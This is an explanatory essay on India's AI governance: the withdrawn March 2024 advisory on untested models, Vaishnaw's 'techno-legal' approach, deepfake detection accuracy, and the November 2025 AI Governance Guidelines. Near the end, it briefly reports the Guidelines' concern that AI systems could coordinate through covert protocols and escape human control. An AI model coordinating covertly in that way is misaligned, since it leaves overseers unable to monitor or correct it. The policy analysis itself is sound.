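# Ashwini Vaishnaw's approach to AI regulation and India's 2025 AI Governance Guidelines

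## India's position up to March 2024 and the withdrawn advisory on untested models

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's Minister of Electronics and Information Technology, argued for several years that India could govern artificial intelligence through existing laws, backed by technical safeguards such as content labels, and did not need a general AI law like the European Union's. The India AI Governance Guidelines, a non-binding framework that the ministry released in November 2025, also found no need for a separate law. Vaishnaw has since changed position. On 23 October 2026 he said that the risks of AI now warrant a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Two weeks earlier he had promised a consultation paper within a month, but Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported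 on 6 December that it was late. India still has no general AI law, and the government has yet to publish what it would put in one.

The ministry, known as MeitY, makes India's policy on the internet and digital services. Vaishnaw also holds the railways and the information and broadcasting portfolios, according to the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). In early 2024, Rajeev Chandrasekhar was minister of state at MeitY, a junior post. Both men spoke about AI in those weeks, and press reports sometimes conflated their statements.

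MeitY's main legal instrument is the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act). The Act's central concept is the "intermediary", meaning anyone who receives, stores or transmits electronic records on behalf of someone else. *Analysis* (Tripathy, 2024), a lawyer's commentary, lists telecom companies, web hosts, search engines, online marketplaces and even cyber cafes among them. Section 79 of the Act exempts intermediaries from liability for what their users post if they exercise due diligence, which the IT Rules of 2021 define. Under Rule 3, a service must tell its users not to share content such as obscene or defamatory material, misinformation and impersonation. A service that neglects these duties can lose its immunity and become liable for its users' content.

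An advisory is a notice in which the ministry tells companies how it expects them to meet such duties. It is not binding under Indian law, as IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, explains. Companies still have reason to obey because, as Tripathy points out, a platform that disregards an advisory may breach the underlying diligence rules, which the government can enforce.

India declined to copy the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act covers AI across the economy and sorts it into four levels of risk, which *India’s Advance on AI Regulation*, a study by Mohanty and Sahu (2024) for the think tank Carnegie India, summarises as "unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal". It bans practices at the top level, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems and leaves minimal-risk systems largely alone. It also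 gives different obligations to the company that develops a system and the company that puts it to use. India's IT Act does not sort systems by risk. Its duties depend on a service's role in handling other people's content, and a company that only builds models may not be an intermediary.

In April 2023, when the EU law was still a draft, India's government told Parliament that it was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of AI". But around the same time MeitY published a blueprint for a Digital India Act, a proposed successor to the IT Act, which referred to the "regulation of high-risk AI systems". Mohanty and Sahu, who interviewed seventeen officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars, write that the government had shifted between hands-off and interventionist positions since 2022 because people inside it disagreed. MeitY itself favoured a "light touch".

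### From deepfakes to Gemini

MeitY first acted in response to deepfakes, which are realistic audio, images or video made or altered with AI. From November 2023 it issued a series of statements about them while maintaining in Parliament that the IT Act was adequate for the problem, according to the legal publisher Chambers. In December it told intermediaries in an advisory to align their terms of use with Rule 3(1)(b), which lists prohibited content, and to communicate their rules in each user's preferred language.

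Sources disagree about the date of this notice. The law firm JSA dates it to 23 December 2023 in *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models*. The ministry's reply to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament, and MeitY's next advisory both give 26 December, which is almost certainly right. In the reply, MeitY described a "zero tolerance policy" towards unlawful content and wanted "100% compliance". Legally, though, the December notice mostly reminded platforms of duties they already had.

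In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", as quoted by the lawyer Sahay (2024). A journalist posted about the exchange on X and alleged bias, because Gemini had given no clear answer to similar questions about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. On 23 February Chandrasekhar said that the answer directly violated the IT Rules and several provisions of the criminal code, according to Udayavani's *Is Modi fascist?* (2024). The next day, after Google had responded, he said that explaining a model's unreliability did not exempt a platform from the law. He added that India's "digital nagriks" (citizens) "are not to be experimented on", as Rediff Money's *Digital Nagriks Not To Be Experimented On, Warns MoS IT To Google*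 (2024) reported.

At an event on a Monday, apparently 26 February, Vaishnaw said that Google should make sure its models were properly trained and that "racial bias and many other biases will not be tolerated", according to a news report reposted in Achiverai's *Google Gemini*. He was warning a named company about its model's output, but the accusation of illegality came from Chandrasekhar, and the remark quoted from Vaishnaw cited no rule that Google had broken.

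### The advisory of 1 March 2024

On 1 March, MeitY issued *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), a notice signed by the official in charge of cyber law. MeitY complained that intermediaries were failing in their diligence, and it went well beyond its December reminder. Anyone offering an "under-testing / unreliable" AI model to users on the "Indian Internet" now needed the "explicit permission of the Government of India". The provider also had to label the model's output as possibly unreliable, and MeitY suggested a "consent popup" as one way to warn users.

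Other clauses applied to AI in general. Weeks before India's general election, platforms had to ensure that their systems did not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections. They had to tell users that handling unlawful content could lead to removal of the material, loss of the account and punishment under the law. If a tool could produce potential deepfakes or misinformation, its output had to carry a permanent label or metadata that could identify the service involved and the "first originator". MeitY demanded compliance "with immediate effect" and a status report within 15 days, and warned of prosecution under the IT Act and criminal law.

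Founders objected at once. Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India" on X, according to the media-law site IPRMENTLAW (2024). *India's Nimble AI Approach*, a brief by Nachiappan from the National University of Singapore, reports that startups warned the requirement could put young companies out of business before they had a working product and would favour large firms that can afford compliance staff. Deccan Herald (2024) reported that others asked who would approve the models and how anyone would decide that a model had been tested.

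Lawyers questioned the legal basis for the ministry's demand. MeitY cited no specific provision, and Tripathy thought the permission clause was arguably an overreach because it tried to create a licensing system that the IT Act does not authorise. JSA found a rule that lets the ministry issue guidance to publishers but doubted that it covered AI governance. Companies would also have found it hard to comply. Tripathy observed that India had no testing standard, certificate or recognised laboratory to establish that a model was "tested", and MeitY had not explained how to apply for permission or what to submit. Amber Sinha, in Tech Policy Press, called the advisory a "rushed foray into AI regulation".

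Both ministers responded on Monday 4 March, and they narrowed the advisory in different ways. Chandrasekhar wrote on X that only "significant" and large platforms would need permission and that startups would not. He presented the process as an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers could otherwise sue. Vaishnaw, speaking at an event in New Delhi, drew the line by sector. The advisory covered models on social media platforms, he said, and did not concern people working on AI in healthcare or agriculture. Lokmat Times' *Ministry brought advisory on AI in interest of citizens' safety* (2024), an agency report, quotes his reasons:

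> "This is necessary for the safety of citizens."

He also mentioned the safety of the democratic process and complained that companies had released models without thorough testing and then apologised. According to The Wire (2024), he insisted that the notice was only advice to "test your model before launching", not a "regulatory framework".

The two exemptions cover different companies. A small social media startup would be exempt only under Chandrasekhar's version, and a large company selling diagnostic software to hospitals only under Vaishnaw's. Neither exemption appeared in the advisory, which MeitY had addressed to "all intermediaries or platforms", and a minister's post on X cannot amend it. The agency report, which is about Vaishnaw, also attributes the X post to "the Minister", so a reader could easily mistake the "insurance policy" argument for Vaishnaw's, but The Wire reproduces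 the post under Chandrasekhar's name.

JSA interpreted both ministers' statements as confirming that compliance was voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with a document that used the word "must", set a deadline and threatened prosecution.

### The replacement of 15 March

MeitY superseded the first notice with a second one two weeks later, again on a Friday evening. The table compares the clauses of the 1 March notice with the new text, drawing on JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models*, IAPP, IPRMENTLAW and Outlook Business' *Govt Removes Permit Requirement For Untested AI Models; Calls For Labelling Content* (2024).

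| Clause of 1 March | On 15 March |
|---|---|
| Government permission for under-tested or unreliable models | Dropped |
| Status report within 15 days | Dropped |
| Label warning that output may be unreliable | Kept; a pop-up "or equivalent" would do |
| No unlawful content through AI tools | Kept, and extended to content unlawful under any other law in force |
| No bias, discrimination or threat to elections | Kept |
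| Notice to users of the consequences of unlawful content | Kept |
| Label or metadata on potential deepfakes and misinformation | Kept, with metadata to identify a user or computer resource that later alters the content |
| Warning of prosecution | Kept |

Some commentators described the second text as harsher than the first on points that had barely changed. JSA lists the warning of criminal penalties among the changes, and IAPP says the new version expanded the consequences of non-compliance, but MeitY had already threatened prosecution under both the IT Act and criminal law on 1 March. JSA also treats the application to all platforms as an extension, but the original had covered all of them too, and only Chandrasekhar's post had suggested otherwise. The ministry did not write his promise to startups into the 15 March text. Small companies, like all others, no longer needed permission,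 but every other duty still applied to them.

The legal objections therefore remained after the permission clause was dropped. JSA welcomed the revision but found no clear legal basis for it, no definition of "unreliable" and no guidance on what an acceptable label looks like. IPRMENTLAW pointed out that no AI company can guarantee that its system is fully reliable, so a rule for unreliable models in practice applies to all of them. The ministry had also left "integrity of the electoral process" undefined, and IPRMENTLAW asked whether a chatbot's factual answer about a party leader might count as a threat to it. This was a plausible concern after the Gemini affair, and a company unsure of the answer could protect itself by having its model refuse questions about politicians.

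Tripathy's remaining objections were practical. Bias can enter a model anywhere between design and use, and some of it shows up only in a particular setting, so no company can promise to eliminate it. Many Indian languages give nouns a grammatical gender, so a check for gender bias designed for English will not work for them. Tracing the origin of content is expensive, and WhatsApp had already struggled with a similar demand to trace messages. Tripathy also expected the duties to reach developers who are not intermediaries, because platforms would write those duties into their contracts with model suppliers.

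MeitY officials described the new advisory as guidance, not a regulatory framework, much as Vaishnaw had described the old one. Mohanty and Sahu found that the new advisory was still in force in November 2024.

### A quick correction, or pressure without a law

Nachiappan takes the episode as evidence of "nimbleness". On this view, the government made a mistake, heard the complaints and corrected it within a fortnight, which a legislature could not have done with a statute. The government did drop both the permission requirement and the status report. MeitY may never have wanted them, since an official told Mohanty and Sahu that the advisory resulted from another agency's influence. However, the official was anonymous, and anyone at the ministry would have been glad to disown the advisory by then because it had become an embarrassment.

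The less flattering reading links the advisory to the dispute over Gemini. A minister of state declared the chatbot's answer about the prime minister illegal, the senior minister warned the company that biases would not be tolerated, and within days the ministry wanted to approve unreliable models before Indians could use them. JSA and Outlook Business both connect these events, though the sequence does not prove that the dispute led to the advisory. Amnesty International (2026) sees a longer pattern, in which successive amendments to the IT Rules since 2021 have expanded state control over online content and weakened procedural safeguards. Amnesty is a committed critic and its complaint concerns binding rules, so it is more context for the March advisory than evidence about it.

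Still, the pressure reading explains more of what happened. A quick correction would explain why MeitY dropped two clauses, but not why it kept the ones that told platforms to prevent loosely defined harms and reminded them that they could be prosecuted if they failed. An advisory suits this use well because the ministry can tell lawyers who ask for its legal authority that it has only offered guidance, while a platform that depends on section 79 still has to consider the risk of ignoring it. India had kept to its statement of April 2023 and passed no AI law, but Google had learned within about a week that an answer about the prime minister could draw rebukes from two ministers.

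## Vaishnaw's case for technical safeguards over a general AI law, 2024 to February 2026

In the two years after the March 2024 advisory, Vaishnaw argued more broadly for governing AI without a general law. He called his approach "techno-legal", meaning that it combines legal duties with technical tools that carry them out or check that they are met. MeitY was funding such tools by October 2024, when the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI development programme, selected eight "responsible AI" projects, according to News On AIR's *IndiaAI Mission Selects Eight Responsible AI Projects* (2024).

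In a 2025 article for the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, Vaishnaw wrote that "heavy-handed" regulation might stifle innovation, while leaving governance to the market often concentrated power in a few hands. He said India was instead following a "pragmatic, techno-legal approach". The government would pay universities to develop tools against deepfakes, privacy problems and cyberattacks rather than rely "solely on legislation".

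On 15 September 2025, Vaishnaw said at NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, that many other countries "pass a law, and then believe that AI safety will come", as quoted in Daily Excelsior's *India adopts techno legal approach for AI safety*. He also said that where regulation and innovation conflict, "we tend to tilt more towards innovation". Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation* quotes him as saying, "Technology should be allowed to evolve first."

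A month later he told a conference that AI "cannot be regulated simply by passing a law", according to NDTV's *India Will Have Deepfake Regulations Very Soon* (2025). In the same speech he promised regulations on deepfakes. The Pioneer's *Regulation on deepfakes soon, two semiconductor units operational now* (2025) reported that he expected rules backed by technology to work better than the approach of the European Union, "where they simply focus on regulating things".

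At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Vaishnaw added that deepfake detectors had to be accurate enough to withstand judicial scrutiny, according to News On AIR's *Union Minister Vaishnaw says AI regulation must follow techno-legal approach* (2026).

By the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February, he was putting more weight on legal measures. On 16 February he said, "Innovation without trust is a liability", and called for both "technical guardrails" and mandatory labels, according to Republic World's *In Talks With Over 30 Countries On Technical And Legal Solutions* (2026). The next day he said he wanted "a stronger regulation on deepfakes", according to Kanchwala's *India in Talks with Social Media Platforms on Age-Based Restrictions* (2026). On 20 February, the day India's binding deepfake rules took effect, he called watermarking "essential" and said that three countries,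 which he did not name, wanted frameworks like India's. He had "not found anyone who has opposed it", according to Lokmat Times' *What is illegal offline is illegal online* (2026).

### Three claims in the argument

Vaishnaw is right that passing a law does not make AI safe, but this does little to show that India should go without one. A law can require companies to use technical safeguards, as the EU's AI Act does. The human rights organisation WITNESS notes in *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) that the EU is incorporating an open technical standard for tracing content into a code of practice under the Act. It is therefore an exaggeration to contrast India with a Europe that only regulates.

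He also claims that technical tools can carry out legal duties. This is an empirical claim, and the answer differs from tool to tool.

The preference for innovation is a choice of priorities that doesn't follow from the other two claims, so someone could accept both claims and still want a general law. It also gives a regulator little guidance in a particular case, because Vaishnaw did not say how much harm would outweigh that preference. He did decide that the harm from deepfakes was serious enough for binding rules.

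### The safety institute and its projects

Vaishnaw announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. IndiaAI, the MeitY division that runs the mission, describes the institute's "hub and spoke" structure in *India Takes the Lead* (2025). Universities, research bodies and private partners join a central hub and take up projects. In his NITI Aayog speech, Vaishnaw called the institute "virtual" and said that each member of the network had taken one problem to solve.

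The mission's first round produced the eight projects of October 2024. In the second round, it chose five projects from more than 400 proposals and announced them in *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (Press Information Bureau, 2025). Of these 13 projects, the table shows the eight that deal with deepfakes, bias or unlearning, four from each round. The IITs are the Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's leading public engineering universities.

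| Problem | Institutions | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Machine unlearning | IIT Jodhpur | Remove chosen material from open-source generative models with little loss of performance |
| Biased datasets | IIT Roorkee | Generate synthetic data and correct bias during training |
| Bias in healthcare | National Institute of Technology Raipur | Reduce bias in medical image analysis and diagnosis |
| Fairness certification | IIIT Delhi and the Telecommunication Engineering Center | Assess the risk of bias, choose measures and test the system |
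| Gender bias in farming chatbots and similar models | Digital Futures Lab and Karya | Build public benchmarks |
| Deepfakes ("Saakshya") | IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras | Detect deepfakes with several cooperating AI agents |
| Deepfakes and forged signatures ("AI Vishleshak") | IIT Mandi and Himachal Pradesh's forensic service | Build detectors that resist manipulation and explain their findings |
| Voice deepfakes | IIT Kharagpur | Detect cloned voices in real time |

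The other five cover explainable models for monitoring crowds, privacy-preserving training, audits that involve citizens, risk assessment for language models, and security testing. The Press Information Bureau published the government's annex on the first round, which describes what each project is meant to build. The October 2025 announcement gives little more than titles, and neither document reports any results.

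Vaishnaw gave the only performance figure, saying in October 2025 that an IIT Jodhpur system could detect any deepfake with over 90% accuracy. He did not say which clips the researchers had tested it on. He had praised the institute's detection work in September, three weeks before IndiaAI announced Saakshya, so the figure probably does not come from work funded by that grant.

This division lets each university work on problems it knows. But the institute is a research network, and none of these announcements gives it the power to inspect a company's model or stop a release. This fits Vaishnaw's stated reluctance to create a regulator.

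### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark is a signal hidden in an image or sound, while a provenance record is information attached to the file about how it was made. The most developed open standard for provenance records is C2PA, backed by Adobe, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Under C2PA, software that creates or edits a file records what it did and signs the entry cryptographically. Another program can later check the signature to see whether anyone has altered the file or the record.

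Both tools help meet the duty to label synthetic content, which MeitY included in its March 2024 advisory and made binding in February 2026. They fail when the mark is lost or was never added. A screenshot doesn't preserve the attached record, and a fraudster can choose software that adds none, so a missing record does not prove that a clip is genuine.

WITNESS says the way India wrote the duty adds problems. Each platform may use its own format, which other platforms may be unable to read. The rules prohibit tampering with the metadata but do not require cryptographic signatures, without which nobody can reliably tell whether it has changed. The required identifier points to the platform's computer system and does not record what the AI did to the content. WITNESS had sent MeitY critical comments on the draft in November 2025, so Vaishnaw's remark about finding no opponents holds at most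 for the general idea of labelling, which WITNESS supports.

ThePrint's *‘Tech-agnostic’ but stricter* (2026) reports that Adobe's Andy Parsons, a backer of C2PA, called it "not a silver bullet" at a summit panel. Panellists also noted that social networks and messaging services had adopted such standards unevenly. IndiaAI had listed watermarking and labelling among the themes of its second funding round, but none of the five winners is a watermarking project.

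### Deepfake detection and the courtroom standard

A detector looks for traces of AI generation in the clip itself, so it can work where there is no label. Detectors help large social media platforms meet their duty under the February 2026 rules to verify users' declarations about whether their uploads are synthetic. WITNESS reports from its own benchmark that current detectors perform inconsistently across file types, media and settings, with significant errors both in flagging real content as synthetic and in passing synthetic content as real. A platform that relies on a detector may take down real footage of police violence, for example, and the rules give the person who posted it no right to notice or appeal.

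A hypothetical example shows why an accuracy figure like Vaishnaw's says so little. Suppose users upload 10,000 clips, of which 100 are fake. A detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine clips. It flags 95 fakes and 495 genuine clips (5% of 9,900), so the share of flagged clips that are fake is

95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%.

About five out of six flags are wrong, even though the detector classified 95% of the clips correctly. A program that called every clip genuine would be right about 99% of them and detect no fakes. For 95% of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only five of the 9,900 genuine clips, about a hundredth as many as it does now.

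A court can rely on a detector's flags more than a platform can, because it examines clips that someone has already disputed. If half of 1,000 disputed clips were fake, the same detector would flag 475 fakes and 25 genuine clips, so 95% of its flags would be right. A flag might be useful evidence alongside witnesses and phone records, but a 5% chance of error would make it a poor basis for a criminal conviction by itself.

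The judge would also need to know the error rate for the kind of recording in dispute, such as a compressed voice message in Marathi, and how often such recordings turn out to be fake. Vaishnaw's demand is therefore sensible, but "over 90 per cent" does not show that a detector meets it. AI Vishleshak, which involves a state forensic service and aims to produce explainable findings, is the funded project closest to this purpose.

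### Bias mitigation

Developers can reduce bias by rebalancing the training data, changing how the model learns or testing its output for different groups. These methods help developers follow the March 2024 advisory's instruction that AI systems should not permit bias or discrimination, and the fairness principle in the Guidelines. iSPIRT, a volunteer technology group that promotes techno-legal regulation, describes an automated check in *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation*. When a dataset enters a secure computing environment, software calculates its demographic make-up and compares this with a baseline set by regulators.

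Someone still has to set the baseline for measuring bias. A model trained on medical data that matches India's population can still miss more disease in women if doctors originally diagnosed women less carefully. Checking for unequal treatment may also require data on gender, caste or religion that companies are not supposed to collect under privacy rules. Vaishnaw nonetheless said in October 2025, according to The Pioneer, that two large Indian models then in development would be free of the biases found in Western ones. He offered no test for this, and Tripathy had said that no company could make that kind of promise about its own system.

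### Machine unlearning

At Davos, Vaishnaw said that India was developing technology to ensure "proper unlearning" before companies deploy their models. Machine unlearning means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. It avoids retraining the model without that data, which is very expensive for a large model. Unlearning could help fulfil a person's right to have data erased under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023.

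Unlearning is difficult because a model does not store each person's data in a separate place. Adjusting it to remove one piece of information can damage others, which is why IIT Jodhpur's project aims to limit the loss of performance. It is also hard to prove that the information is gone, because a differently worded question may bring it back. Unlearning also does not change copies of an open-source model that people have already downloaded.

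A government white paper, as summarised by the law firm AMLEGALS, says that removing people's data may reduce a model's accuracy or weaken its representation of minorities. It proposes "impact-aware data withdrawal", meaning that a company would assess the effect on fairness before deleting anything. This may be reasonable, but it would let the company weigh a deletion request that it would otherwise have to carry out against the quality of its model.

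### The white paper of January 2026

That document, *Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework*, came from the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, not Vaishnaw's ministry. It was released on 23 January 2026, three days after Vaishnaw's remarks at Davos, according to IANS's *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance*. A month earlier, the office held a roundtable on the subject with iSPIRT and the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, according to New Kerala's *India's AI Governance Shift* (2025).

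The paper defines the techno-legal approach more precisely than Vaishnaw's speeches do. Companies would build legal requirements into an AI system at five stages, which the Independent Directors Databank lists as data collection, protection of data in use, training and assessment, safe operation, and AI agents. For instance, they might require proof of consent before a program can open a file, or keep logs that an auditor can check. According to AMLEGALS, systems that could affect life, liberty, health or access to justice would be assessed before use and audited afterwards. This is closer to the EU's risk tiers than Vaishnaw's contrast with Europe suggests, although the paper has no legal force.

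The paper also proposes new institutions to support the tools. The safety institute would become the main centre for "evaluating, testing, and ensuring the safety of AI systems", as quoted in New Kerala's *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026). A national database would collect reports of failures, and companies would make voluntary commitments in return for incentives.

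However, according to DT Next's *Flagging governance risks*, the paper describes many of the current tools as immature, unstandardised and without formal legal recognition. It also finds that existing laws mostly take effect after harm has occurred, and that smaller firms and public agencies often lack the skills to audit their systems. So an office of Vaishnaw's own government endorsed his approach but considered neither the existing laws nor the tools sufficient yet.

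### Whether tools can bind anyone

Critics object that a technical safeguard binds nobody unless a law requires its use and provides a remedy when it fails. Sinha (2025) made this point about the Guidelines in *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, calling them "conspicuously light on accountability and liability questions" and dependent on industry self-regulation. Only deepfakes, a politically sensitive issue, had been singled out for regulation.

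Defenders reply that the tools supplement the law. The government said in a Press Information Bureau release (2025) that India combines legal safeguards with technology "rather than relying only on laws or market forces". iSPIRT goes further and argues that India has too few judges and auditors to police AI by hand for 1.4 billion people, so that "architecture enforces what law requires". Its volunteers were answering Rahul Matthan, who doubted that technical systems could establish who is liable when several companies contribute to a harm. They propose tamper-evident logs that record which model and operator handled each request, without storing the request's content.

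iSPIRT has a stake in the answer, since it promotes this kind of system and helped to organise the roundtable behind the white paper. Its point about scale is still a good one: automatic checks can cover far more cases than inspectors can. But a log shows only what happened. A legislature or court has to decide who pays for it, and iSPIRT's own slogan presupposes a law that requires something.

The reply therefore works best where India already has a clear duty, as with impersonation or the misuse of personal data. It is much weaker where the duty is missing or falls on the wrong company, as with labelling. A developer could mark synthetic content most easily when its model produces it, which would spare platforms much of the guesswork of detection. But WITNESS points out that India's rules place the burden on the platforms that host the content and let model developers decide whether to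 mark it.

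## The India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025

Work on the Guidelines began before Vaishnaw's "techno-legal" speeches. According to the Centre for Internet & Society, the subcommittee that wrote the first draft was formed on 9 November 2023. MeitY published the draft for comment in January 2025. Mondaq's *AI Governance Guidelines* notes that it drew largely on the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The draft also recommended a permanent committee to coordinate the ministries. Storyboard18's *Govt panel report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) took its headline from the draft: "Regulation should aim to minimise the risk of harm".

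More than 2,500 submissions followed. In July 2025 MeitY appointed a new drafting committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, to review them and write the final text. Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, presented the guidelines on 5 November. The Press Information Bureau's announcement, *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), quotes Sood and two senior MeitY officials but not Vaishnaw. The guidelines' conclusions fit what Vaishnaw had been saying, although the committee wrote them.

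A news report reposted in LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) says the final text was "significantly changed" from a draft that had stressed minimising risk, and that it instead promoted innovation with guardrails and dropped much of the OECD groundwork. The glossary's definition of AI still follows the OECD's wording closely, and the proposal for a coordinating body survived under a new name. Ravindran explained that the committee had avoided the word "regulation" because "we don't want it to be viewed as something that throttles AI adoption".

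### The committee and its brief

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) list eleven committee members. Five were officials from MeitY, its IndiaAI division or the telecommunications department: Abhishek Singh, Kavita Bhatia, Abhishek Aggarwal, Avinash Agarwal and Shreeppriya Gopalakrishnan, the lead writer. The other six were Ravindran, Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the researcher Kalika Bali, the lawyer Rahul Matthan, Amlan Mohanty (co-author of the Carnegie India study) and iSPIRT co-founder Sharad Sharma. Ravindran, Ghosh and Sharma had also served on the earlier subcommittee. No sectoral regulator, consumer group or civil liberties organisation was represented.

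Matthan and iSPIRT had already disagreed publicly about techno-legal regulation. The committee's chapter on it repeats iSPIRT's slogan about architecture enforcing the law, but recommends techno-legal tools only to "buttress" existing laws and policies. This reads like a compromise between their positions.

MeitY asked the committee for a framework, justified by India's circumstances, that would promote AI innovation and adoption while mitigating risks. It also wanted practical guidance that would make business easier and Indian firms more competitive. Given that brief, the committee was unlikely to propose a strict licensing law.

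### Seven sutras, borrowed from banking

The committee took its seven principles, or sutras, from an August 2025 report on AI in finance by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. "Trust is the Foundation" treats public trust as a condition for adoption. "People First" means human oversight and, as far as possible, final human control. "Fairness and Equity" is about preventing discrimination, particularly against marginalised communities, and "Accountability" is about assigning responsibility clearly. "Understandable by Design" means providing explanations that users and regulators can follow, where technically feasible. "Safety, Resilience and Sustainability" covers robust systems and economical use of resources.

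The remaining sutra, "Innovation over Restraint", has attracted the most attention. In full, it reads: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint."

Taken literally, this sutra is a tie-breaker. Suppose a regulator can either allow a crop-advice chatbot now or hold it back for six months of further checks, and expects the same harm to farmers either way. Under the sutra, the regulator should allow it. If the checks would probably catch dangerous advice about pesticides, other things are no longer equal and the sutra doesn't apply. It also covers only "responsible" innovation. Vaishnaw's stated tilt towards innovation is stronger, because it applies even when other things are not equal.

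The committee's advice to regulators is closer to Vaishnaw's own leaning. It advises them to avoid "compliance-heavy requirements", such as mandatory approvals and licences, "unless deemed necessary", and to prioritise real and present harm or threats to life, livelihood or well-being. MeitY's permission clause of March 2024 would probably not have met that standard.

The principles are also weaker outside banking. The Reserve Bank supervises the firms it regulates, and its committee paired the principles with detailed measures such as board-approved AI policies and tiered reporting of AI failures. A company that sells a recruitment tool or a companion chatbot has no comparable supervisor.

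### Why no separate law, and where existing law falls short

The committee concluded that "at this stage, a separate law to regulate AI is not needed", given its current assessment of risks. It preferred to regulate uses of AI through the authorities already responsible for each sector, rather than regulate the underlying technology. An annex lists existing laws that apply to particular harms. For example, criminal law and the IT Act cover impersonation by deepfake, and the Consumer Protection Act covers false claims about an AI product.

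Some of these matches are thin. For discrimination by recruitment software the committee lists four statutes, which protect people on grounds such as disability, gender, caste or tribe. A tool that rejected applicants for their religion would seem to fall outside all four. The committee conceded the general point and called for an "urgent" review of the law. It discussed several gaps in detail:

- **Who counts as an intermediary.** The IT Act's definition predates modern AI and does not distinguish developers, deployers (companies that put a system to use) and users. The committee wanted Parliament to amend the Act so that each has a clear status and clear duties.
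- **Liability for generated content.** Section 79 protects a service that does not initiate a transmission, choose its recipient or modify its content. A chatbot composes its answer, so the committee thought that many AI systems would not qualify. Losing immunity doesn't settle who must pay, though. If a bank's chatbot defames a customer, the model's developer and the bank could each blame the other.
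- **Data protection.** The Digital Personal Data Protection Act requires companies to collect data for a stated purpose, which sits badly with a general model whose later uses nobody can list. The committee also asked how far the exemption for publicly available personal data extends to training.
- **Copyright.** The "fair dealing" exceptions cover private use and research but not commercial or institutional research, so they may not cover much AI training. The committee suggested that a separate copyright panel consider an exception for text and data mining, with protection for rights holders.

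A month later, on 3 December, Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha, the lower house, that the data protection law covered all AI apps and models, according to Lokmat Times' *AI apps, AI models covered under latest personal data protection law* (2025). That is compatible with the committee's findings. The committee had also assumed that the Act applied, but it had asked the harder question of what the Act required of a company training a model.

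### Liability, voluntary commitments and human control

The committee proposed a graded system of liability, in which a company's responsibility would depend on its function, the level of risk it could anticipate and the care it took. A developer that tested a medical model and warned of its limits would bear less liability than a clinic that ignored the warning. But the Guidelines contain no risk thresholds or rules for dividing damages, so a judge could not apply the scheme as it stands. The Reserve Bank's committee had recommended tolerance towards first-time or one-off failures in finance. Ravindran's committee noted this, said the rule of law was "paramount" and left enforcement to each regulator.

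Most safeguards would begin as voluntary commitments, such as industry codes, technical standards, self-certification and published transparency reports. Low-risk applications might need only transparency reports and a way to complain, while systems used in health or finance might need more. In return, companies could get technical help, public recognition, access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials with some legal immunity) or an advantage in attracting venture capital. As the industry matured, regulators could make some commitments mandatory.

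The committee was not consistent about how soon these measures should become binding. In its chapter on accountability, it writes that organisations "should" set up complaints procedures, but the recommendations at the end of the chapter use the word "mandate". Elsewhere, the committee recommends that India "require" human oversight in sensitive sectors. The guidelines are not binding, so a regulator would have to issue these rules.

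The committee wanted a national database of AI incidents to find out which harms occur in practice. It would draw on local databases run by regulators and other authorised bodies, and companies could report confidentially without the threat of penalties. India already requires organisations to report cybersecurity incidents to the national response team, CERT-In, within six hours and to keep logs for 180 days. An organisation would therefore have to report a break-in that caused its AI system to leak data, but a system that wrongly refused people loans would enter the new database only if somebody chose to report it.

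The committee also considered loss of control, including the possibility of AI systems coordinating through covert protocols. It recommended that people be able to review or override a system at critical decision points, and that critical sectors have monitoring and audit trails. For high-speed trading, where people are too slow to intervene, it suggested automatic circuit breakers and built-in limits.

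### A foetal scan as a test of the scheme

One of the committee's examples involves India's Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act, which bans using prenatal tests to determine a foetus's sex because some families abort girls. The committee warned that people could misuse AI models for radiology images to determine sex, and asked for a review of the Act. It did not explain how such a case would be handled, but its other recommendations, taken together, suggest an approach.

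Suppose a hospital uses a model to look for abnormalities in ultrasound scans. The model may have learned to recognise a foetus's sex even if nobody designed it to, and a user might extract the answer with a suitable question or a small modification. If a doctor runs a scan to find out the sex, or tells the parents, the Act already applies, with or without AI. But the Act mainly regulates clinics, which must register, and their equipment and staff. It fits less well when a hospital takes a scan for a proper medical reason and someone later feeds a copy to software elsewhere. The software company isn't a clinic and may never have used a scanner, so a court would have to decide whether analysing an existing image counts as a prohibited test.

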